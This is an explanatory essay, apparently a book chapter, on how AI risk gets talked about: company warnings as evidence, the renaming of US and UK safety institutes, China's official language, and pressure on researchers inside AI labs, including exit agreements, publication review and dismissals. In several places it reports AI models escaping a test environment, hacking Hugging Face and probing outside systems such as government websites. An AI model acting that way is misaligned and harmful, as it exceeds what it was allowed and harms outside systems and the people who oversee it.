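For listeners, what matters is how much more likely the company would be to issue a warning if the danger were real. Take again a listener who sees a 20% chance that a system is dangerous, and suppose that its maker would issue a general warning 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were safe. The warning should raise the listener's belief only to 27%:

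(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

A costly action can be much better evidence. Suppose the company would delay its next model 50% of the time if the danger were real, but only 10% of the time otherwise. A delay should then raise the belief to 56%:

(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 56%

Amodei says that Anthropic recently delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. The delay is stronger evidence than another essay that the company means its warnings, if outsiders can confirm it and rule out ordinary causes such as a shortage of chips.

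Anthropic's warnings also come with a reassurance from Amodei, who writes that AI can be built safely and that, with the right choices, the risks can be made "very small". Anthropic needs people to believe this far more than it needs them to be afraid, because without that claim the company would have no good reason to exist. Anthropic would therefore probably make the claim whether or not it was true.

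## How governments change the official language of AI risk

A government can also change how people talk about AI's dangers by rewriting its own documents. Once a term such as "AI safety" is in an agency's name or a research agreement, officials use it to decide which jobs to advertise, which grants to fund and which tests to run, and applicants describe their work to match. If officials then drop the term, a researcher who tests whether AI models deceive people may continue under a different label or stop working on the subject. Outsiders see the same new term in both cases, so a change of name is weak evidence that the work has changed.

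"Safety" was a broad word from the start. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. They agreed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also listed "unintended issues of control", fairness, privacy and bias, so people who feared extinction and people who feared racist hiring software could both find their concern in the declaration. This breadth made the word easy to agree on, but it also gave politicians who disliked one of these concerns a reason to stop using the word for any of them.

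"Security" usually means protection against human attackers, such as hackers, terrorists and foreign states. A model that escaped its developers' control would threaten security too, but an official who hears the word will probably think of human attackers first.

### From "safety" to "opportunity" and "security"

The American vice president, JD Vance, rejected the older vocabulary at a later summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Roll Call, transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He argued that restricting AI now would protect established companies and paralyse a promising technology. Near the end he added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety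 go out the window, but focus matters".

Vance finished with a story about holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but serve liberty in the right ones, and suggested that AI is similar. The comparison covers misuse but leaves out loss of control, because a sword does not act on its own.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. It called President Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based" and the tone of earlier summits "pessimistic and foreboding". The Bletchley countries, however, had opened their declaration with AI's "enormous global opportunities" before warning of catastrophe.

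Three days after Vance spoke, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would study serious risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". He also said its work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed that it had focused on security from the start.

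British ministers had probably decided on the new name before Vance's speech, because three days is very little time to choose one and plan a new team with the Home Office. They may still have had the new American administration in mind. Britain and the United States had both just refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, though a British spokesman said, in an Associated Press report carried by Newsday, "This is not about the U.S."

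Kyle gave Parliament a fuller explanation on 24 February, recorded in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He said the new name better described what the team had always done, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. He also warned that risks might come not only from people who misuse AI but "from the models themselves". The government therefore still recognised the risk of losing control of AI, though it had dropped the word "safety". In its statement on the change, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of AI companies, objected instead that the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence, and that this carried security risks of its own.

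In March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, sent a new agreement to the organisations that worked with the US AI Safety Institute. According to a WIRED report, republished as EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and no longer mentioned tools for labelling AI-generated content. It now asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

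The phrase "human flourishing" entered the government's language on AI from party politics. The 2024 Republican platform, quoted by The National, promised AI "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI repeated "human flourishing" and called for systems "free from ideological bias". By March, both phrases were in an agreement for people who measure how software performs, and a researcher asked WIRED what it even means for humans to flourish.

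In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had long served as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". It is unclear which limits he meant, because the institute wrote guidelines it had no power to enforce. Axios had reported in February that some members of Congress had already backed a bipartisan bill to rename the institute.

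Trump went further on 23 July with an order about the AI that the government buys. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). If a seller breaks these rules, fails to fix the problem and loses its contract as a result, it must pay for shutting the system down. The order leaves room for compromise by letting a company disclose its model's instructions to show what judgements it has built in. It also requires the White House budget office, which writes the detailed guidance, to make exceptions where appropriate for national security systems.

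The White House could point to one company's image generator, which had shown the Founding Fathers and the Pope with the wrong race or sex. An agency that needs accurate answers has good reason to avoid such a product. But the order also calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI", although people in the AI debate usually reserve "existential threat" for human extinction. It does not mention loss of control. Brookings pointed out that the AI Action Plan, released the same month, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

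The last of these changes came on 29 May 2026, when NIST removed "safety" from the name of the consortium that had received the March agreement. In NIST's announcement, deputy director Craig Burkhardt said the agency wanted to encourage "more extraordinary AI technological innovations".

### What changed under the new names

The table compares the risks that the American institute and its consortium covered before and after these changes.

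| Risk | Under Biden | Since the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Part of the institute's work | Part of CAISI's work; NIST restarted a consortium group on them in 2026 |
| Cyberattacks | Part of the institute's work | Part of CAISI's work |
| Models that become deceptive and dangerous | Part of the institute's work | CAISI's announced tasks mention "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' AI |
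| Misinformation and deepfakes | In the consortium agreement | Out of the agreement in March 2025; a consortium group studies misinformation from 2026 |
| Unfairness | In the consortium agreement | Out of the agreement in March 2025; a 2026 consortium group has "Bias Effects" in its name |

Much of the work continued, and some of what had stopped later resumed. But the group on misinformation is meant to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, so it probably deals more with models that mislead their users than with political deepfakes.

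The third row matters most for catastrophic risk. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A tester can demonstrate that a model helps with a cyberattack, but nobody can do the same for the risk that a future model will escape human control. CAISI could still study loss of control under this instruction, and a test showing that an American model deceived its developers would surely count as a demonstration. But an official with a small budget could easily read the instruction as a reason to avoid the subject.

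Lutnick also gave CAISI the new tasks of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and assessing AI from adversaries. In the autumn of 2025, CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it judged less secure than American ones. An agency that promotes American AI abroad may find it awkward to report that an American model is dangerous.

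Observers disagreed about how much the new name meant. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn from long-term risk towards speed and competitiveness. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The group wants stronger AI safeguards and had feared that the government would close the institute. It was probably relieved, and it also had a tactical reason to welcome what was left.

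Staff numbers would be better evidence than names, but they are hard to establish. In February 2025 reporters learned of a plan to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the plan was aimed at people still on probation, who included most of the AI institute's staff because the institute was so new. The institute's director had already announced her departure. WIRED reported in March that NIST had fired dozens of people, far fewer than 500. More may have left later. Axios could not tell whether the administration disliked the institute's subject or was just firing whoever was easiest to fire.

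Britain's institute seems to have changed less. It gained a team on criminal misuse, and in July 2025, five months after losing "safety" from its name, it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. By 2026 the AI Security Institute was part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and described its mission as understanding "the risks posed by advanced AI". That is broad enough to include almost anything the old name did, at least for the most capable models. But on the day Kyle renamed the institute, he also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The government therefore tests Anthropic's models and also hopes to benefit from them, which could make it reluctant to publish bad results.

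The American consortium is the hardest to judge. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST had not published any records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments since it began in 2024, so outsiders can't compare its work before and after the name change. Some of its members still care about loss of control. NIST's list of members includes Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the Center for AI Safety, which warned in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI.

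Members of NIST's AI Consortium cannot freely describe what they do there. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, contains one approved statement that members may make about the consortium, on promoting "innovative and secure development and use of AI". NIST warns that it "will take appropriate action" if they go beyond it. Members may repost NIST's own announcements, and they are supposed to send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. The approved statement denies any government endorsement, so one innocent purpose of the rule is to stop companies from presenting membership as an endorsement of their products. But the rule also prevents a member from telling the public, for example, that the consortium has neglected a serious danger.

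Some researchers had been careful about speaking publicly well before that. One who worked with the US institute told WIRED that dropping safety and fairness from the agreement "speaks for itself", but would not be named "for fear of reprisal". The same person accused other AI researchers of seeking favour with Republicans to stay involved in decisions. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit Eleuther, spoke under her own name and said she was not surprised that rewriting the plan "was necessary to continue to exist".

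If Biderman is right, NIST staff may have dropped some words to protect their work, and their documents are not a reliable record of what they believed. WIRED could not tell whether the new wording would have much effect on most researchers' work. Scientists who run the same tests as before may still hesitate over what to call them. A former Commerce official told Axios that being "allergic" to the word "safety" might do little harm at first, but the government would be in danger later if it knew less about the most powerful models.

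### Caution returns in 2026

Four days after NIST announced the consortium's new name, Trump signed the executive order on frontier models that he had refused to sign in May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two versions as nearly identical. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) begins in familiar language, attributing America's lead to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

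The provisions that follow are much more cautious. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that national security agencies are to build a classified test of how good models are at cyberattacks. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to be covered, and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release. Trump also included a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Even so, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the order as a sturdier basis for reviewing models than Biden's, because the government would have a way to measure when a model had become dangerous.

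Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), a Lawfare article, places this episode at the start of a new licensing system. The Brennan Center (2026) called it a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. According to Stratfor, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI added that it did not want this to become the normal procedure.

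Officials finished the promised framework in early August but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. The centre calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner still could not establish which models it covered. The companies may have had their own reasons to cooperate, as Just Security suggests, but the Commerce Department had just shown what it could do to a company that displeased it. The government had changed its vocabulary more than its work in 2025, but in the summer of 2026 it changed its conduct a great deal while still using the word "voluntary".

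The administration had mocked worries about safety, and the simplest explanation for why it started to restrict models is that the models had become good at hacking. The order's central test measures cyber capabilities, and a government can fear a hacking tool without believing that AI will escape human control. The officials' alarm is also more credible than a campaigner's would be, because they had spent a year promising not to hold the industry back.

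Politics may also have played a part. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic "entirely arbitrary". An Amazon report about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, had apparently prompted it, and there were no agreed thresholds for what was too dangerous to release. Transformer could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to "crush a company" they disliked. Spite is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI faced restrictions two weeks later despite having much better relations with the administration. Officials may still have treated Anthropic more harshly than necessary.

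After the change, American officials still spoke mostly of security and did not return to the language of Bletchley. In September Trump dismissed fears of AI as a hoax. He seems to have accepted that particular models were dangerous in particular ways, without being persuaded by campaigners who warn about extinction. Lutnick's phrase "demonstrable risks" would also allow for such dangers.

Britain returned more clearly to the older language. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a release his office titled "We need to draw a line in the sand". He warned that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks.

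Burnham's office presents this as a response to what AI can now do. Kyle's warning about "the models themselves" shows that British officials had never abandoned the idea, so a new prime minister could take it up quickly. Leading an international agreement also brings some prestige, as it did at Bletchley. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter, even though a parliamentary committee asked for one in September. Until there is a law, the new language places little burden on the government or the companies.

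### How China's government talks about AI

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese officials do not have to choose between the two. A Chinese document on "AI safety" may be about loss of control over AI systems, data leaks or political stability, and a translator has to guess which. Foreigners can therefore easily overestimate or overlook the Chinese government's concern about catastrophe.

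China's government presents AI in its economic plans mainly as something for people to use. The State Council's AI+ Initiative, published in August 2025, aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The state newspapers discussed earlier tend to criticise American policy more than the technology. Neither the plans nor the newspapers encourage citizens to ask whether China should build less capable AI.

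The Chinese government also controls what AI systems may say. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that could undermine state power. The Associated Press said Trump's order on "woke AI" mimics China's state-driven approach (AP News, *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, 2025). Both governments set political conditions for chatbots, but Trump's order applies only to what federal agencies buy. An American company can refuse the contract and sell the same model to everyone else, while a Chinese company that rejects the rules cannot legally offer its model to the public.

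The 2023 rules do not list AI's dangers among the forbidden subjects, and some official documents discuss loss of control openly. In September 2024 a national standards committee published a framework for AI safety that considers whether future systems might copy themselves, acquire resources and try to take control from humans. China had also accepted the Bletchley statement on catastrophic harm. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and should remain safe, reliable and controllable.

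Chinese scientists have been more specific. Besides Xue Lan, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks, which warns that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems. All three are establishment figures with prominent positions at Tsinghua University, and their warnings fit their government's calls for international cooperation on AI.

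A Chinese scientist would take a greater risk by arguing that the Communist Party's own plan for AI is reckless than by warning about AI's dangers. If few scientists make that argument in public, the others may agree with the plan, or they may be censoring themselves. Foreigners therefore learn more from the warnings that Chinese scientists publish than from the absence of such criticism.

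## Pressure on researchers inside AI companies

American scientists can call the government's AI policy reckless with little risk, but they may lose their jobs or a lot of money if they say the same about their employer. The people who know most about a frontier model usually work for the company that built it. They see test results that outsiders never see, and they generally need the company's permission to discuss those results.

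### What an employer can do

Companies have good reasons to keep some things quiet. Confidentiality rules protect customers' data and methods that rivals would copy, and in AI they also keep attackers from learning how to bypass a model's safeguards. Managers who read papers before publication can catch errors or remove instructions that would help someone build a weapon. Many employees earn shares over several years, which gives them a reason to stay. People who settle a dispute may promise not to criticise each other. Any company also needs to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets.

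The same powers can keep a warning from the public. A confidentiality rule that covers everything inside a company also covers evidence that its product is dangerous. A reviewer can hold back an embarrassing paper by calling it unfinished. Employees who own shares have a reason not to criticize the company, even if no contract mentions criticism, because frightening investors would make their shares worth less. Dismissing one person may quiet many others, who have to guess what they can safely say.

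Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI, whose current and former staff have often talked to reporters. A company that silenced everyone would have no documented cases, so OpenAI is not necessarily the most restrictive.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI far more capable than people, resigned in the same week. Leike's whole announcement was "I resigned." In the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, Piper (2024) explained why people who left OpenAI said so little. The company gave them an agreement that barred them from ever criticising it or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

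Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but an employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called this threat "egregious and unusual". The secrecy made it worse, because people who did not know about the agreement could mistake a former employee's silence for contentment.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, left without signing. That put nearly $2 million at risk for him, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion article arguing for stronger legal protection. Leike did speak up within days, saying he worried that OpenAI had moved away from a culture focused on safety.

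OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then admitted that the exit documents had contained a clause about cancelling vested equity. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that he was embarrassed and "did not know this was happening". Vox responded with incorporation papers from April 2023 for the company that handled OpenAI's equity. Altman had signed these papers, which gave that company sweeping powers, so he had the chance to know what was happening, though he may not have read every clause.

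Altman's defence that OpenAI never took anyone's shares misses the main objection. If a threat works, nobody has to carry it out.

On 23 May, OpenAI dropped the terms. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," it wrote in a memo quoted by NBC Los Angeles (2024). It released former employees from their promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", Quartz reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says this freed most of them. The exception is reasonable where both sides negotiated a settlement, but it left some former employees bound by their promises.

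If the exit agreements had been holding critics back, more of them should have spoken once they were free. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", complaining that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). The timing fits this explanation, but OpenAI was also in the news that month, and its exit terms had never applied to signatories who still worked at the company.

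### Control over what gets published

A company can also mislead the public by choosing which accurate studies to release. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company runs 20 studies of whether its product harms users. Ten find harm and ten do not. The company publishes three of the studies that found harm and nine of those that did not:

3 / (3 + 9) = 25%

Readers see harm in 3 of the 12 published studies, or 25%, when the share among all the company's studies is 50%. Nobody has falsified anything, and each of the 12 papers may be excellent. A reader who knew that the company published 30% of the studies that found harm and 90% of those that didn't could correct the distortion by dividing 3 by 0.3 and 9 by 0.9, which gives 10 studies of each kind. But outsiders rarely know those rates.

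Medical researchers reduce this problem by registering trials before they have results. An AI company could likewise publish a list of the studies it starts. The list would still miss any study that a researcher never proposed because it seemed unlikely to pass review.

OpenAI's staff complained about the review of their research before they complained about advocacy. In 2023, Altman rebuked Helen Toner, then on the board that oversaw him, over a paper she had co-written that implicitly criticised the company (Fortune, 2024). Miles Brundage, who led a team that studied how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI, left in October 2024. He wrote that the company's work was "reviewed from so many different angles" that he struggled to publish on subjects important to him. He objected to the amount of review and did not say that OpenAI had suppressed a particular finding.

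In 2025, four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, wrote in a parting message that September of a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and serving as an advocacy arm for OpenAI, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

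OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should still talk about hard subjects, but that as the leading company in AI it also had to "build the solutions". That aim is reasonable, but it could delay bad news. Solving job losses takes much longer than studying them, so if researchers needed a solution before they could publish, studies of AI's benefits would come out first. Kwon did not announce such a rule, but a cautious reviewer might apply it anyway.

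Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* says that OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, answered to Chris Lehane, who ran the company's global affairs and had written its 2025 submission to the White House on the race with China. Chatterji's team had recently reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That estimate may be correct, but none of the accounts names a study that OpenAI withheld, so outsiders can't tell whether its published research resembles the invented example.

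OpenAI does release some unflattering information. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. It could hardly have kept the incident quiet, because Hugging Face had already found the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement.

### The dismissals of 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case to show how hard it is to prove retaliation, though it is equally hard for the public to rule it out.

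Nine months later OpenAI dismissed three more people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an AI-testing nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face hack. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on an agreement between companies to keep AI models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. Jasmine Wang had helped run OpenAI's programme for making the case that its models are safe.

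When news of the firings broke on 1 October, OpenAI said the three safety researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After the researchers published a letter a week later, the company repeated that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

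In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*), the three wrote that Korbak had tried to follow the company's policies on outside contacts, but that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". They said Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but the department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information for an article about OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor.

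The researchers were defending their reputations, so their account needs checking too. It also confirms that Wang opened the email and Balesni shared documents, which an employer could treat as violations. The main disagreement is about the rules. OpenAI calls them clear, while the researchers say the company was still writing the rules for the investigation. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the rules that applied in the summer, without revealing anything about the people involved.

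OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations behind its firing of safety team members. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. Balesni believes the company dismissed the team members for putting safety before its near-term interests.

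Employers often keep personnel matters private, partly to protect the person they dismissed. But here the secrecy does harm even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three. Their former colleagues also talk to outside evaluators, and they cannot avoid a mistake nobody has described to them. According to the letter, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". It contained no proof that anyone had gone quiet. One sign of that would be whether outside evaluators get the continuing, employee-like access that Altman promised in September.

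Raising concerns only inside the company may not work either. On 29 September, two days before the dismissals became public, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had warned that the company supervised its model tests poorly. According to the summary in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), executives brushed the warnings aside to avoid delaying releases.

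### Cases at other companies

Google had a similar dispute in December 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. Google said that the paper fell short of its standards and that Gebru had resigned, while Gebru says Google fired her. The paper was about harms such as bias and environmental damage, so people who fear catastrophe are not the only ones who face this kind of pressure.

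In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Researchers told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to publish work that made its Gemini model look worse than rivals. DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year.

Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, resigned in February 2025. He said the company had told him to delete a post that ranked its unreleased Grok 3 below several OpenAI models, or lose his job. In March 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Meta, published a memoir critical of the company. Meta called the book false and defamatory, and an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it because her severance agreement forbade disparagement. She testified to a Senate committee the next month. Neither case was about catastrophic risk, but threats of dismissal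 and non-disparagement agreements would also work against someone who warned of it.

Some of Anthropic's severance agreements included a promise not to criticise the company. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in July 2024 that Anthropic was removing this promise from its standard agreements and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so.

### Insiders who speak

Many insiders have warned the public anyway. In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across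 Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Wang and Jacob Coxon signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist.

Because bosses had signed too, most employees probably risked little by adding their names. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Yet 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers on the internet.

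The Decoder noted that the signatories disagreed about the danger. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build machines smarter than people "an insane and suicidal thing to do" when nobody knows how to control them.

Several wanted colleagues to know they were not alone. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that people in different companies and countries can coordinate once they see that the others also want to slow down. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had used similar reasoning earlier in 2026, when they urged limits on military AI. They wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies, and "that strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Kuran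 described this problem, in which people hide a view because they don't know how many others share it.

Six weeks after signing, Coxon went further and announced on X, on 8 September, that he was resigning. He had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic, and he wrote that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He denied that such fears were a "marketing stunt", and he lost his equity in Anthropic by leaving.

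Current employees backed Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks wrote that this could happen within a few years. But neither remark contradicts their employer, whose chief executive also warns of catastrophe. Coxon also said the company was behaving irresponsibly, which is riskier to say for someone who wants to keep working there.

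### What Coxon's resignation changed

The resignation led to many statements in Congress but little legislation. Within three days, dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Representative Ted Lieu pushed his existing bill, which would require AI systems to have an off switch that people control.

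House Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency, and the House was due to sit for only four more days before the election. The senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, told Axios "I think he's wrong" about Coxon and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills.

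Dario Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon's post, and Altman agreed the same day. On 25 September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and on 29 September the heads of six companies signed an accord with Trump that provides for outside auditors. It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. AI companies were also disclosing that month that their models had broken into or probed outside systems, including government websites in OpenAI's case. Those incidents would have worried executives even without any resignation.

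### How far private and public beliefs differ

The letter and the replies to Coxon make it hard to argue that most AI insiders secretly think the danger is nonsense, or that only a few eccentrics take it seriously. But they don't show what the typical employee believes. People who disagreed with "Pacing the Frontier" did not sign it, and neither did people who agreed but were afraid to. Those who resign in protest are likely to be more worried than those who stay.

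The views that researchers feel pressure to hide may also differ between companies. At Anthropic, where the chief executive signed the letter and often talks about catastrophe, an engineer who finds those fears absurd may keep quiet.

Staff seem freer to warn about AI in general than about their own employer. OpenAI's exit agreements forbade criticism of the company, and several later disputes were about a particular company's products, research or safety practices. Some staff do criticize their employer publicly. Swante Scholz of Google, for example, wrote under his own name beside the July letter, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". If staff are generally less free to do this, the public hears more about whether AI is dangerous than about which company is being careless.

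### Whistleblower law

American law gives limited protection to AI company employees who warn about risks. Most whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report illegal conduct, but building a dangerous AI model is often legal. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act also protects people who report dangers to the public, but only if they work for the government. If an OpenAI engineer had foreseen the escape that led to the Hugging Face hack and told a federal agency, the law might not have protected them.

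California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects employees who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to managers, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, so the Hugging Face hack would probably not have qualified. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators also narrowed the group of employees the law protects in late amendments. It now covers mainly staff whose job is to manage the most serious risks, so an ordinary engineer who comes across a danger may not be protected.

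Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Workers would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed, and their employers could not force them to take a retaliation claim to private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version of these protections. None of the three proposals had become law when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in August.

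A company could object that an employee who expects to be fired for real misconduct might report a danger first and then call the firing retaliation. Courts already judge such claims in finance, where similar protections have existed for years, but they need the employer to explain its reasons and produce evidence.

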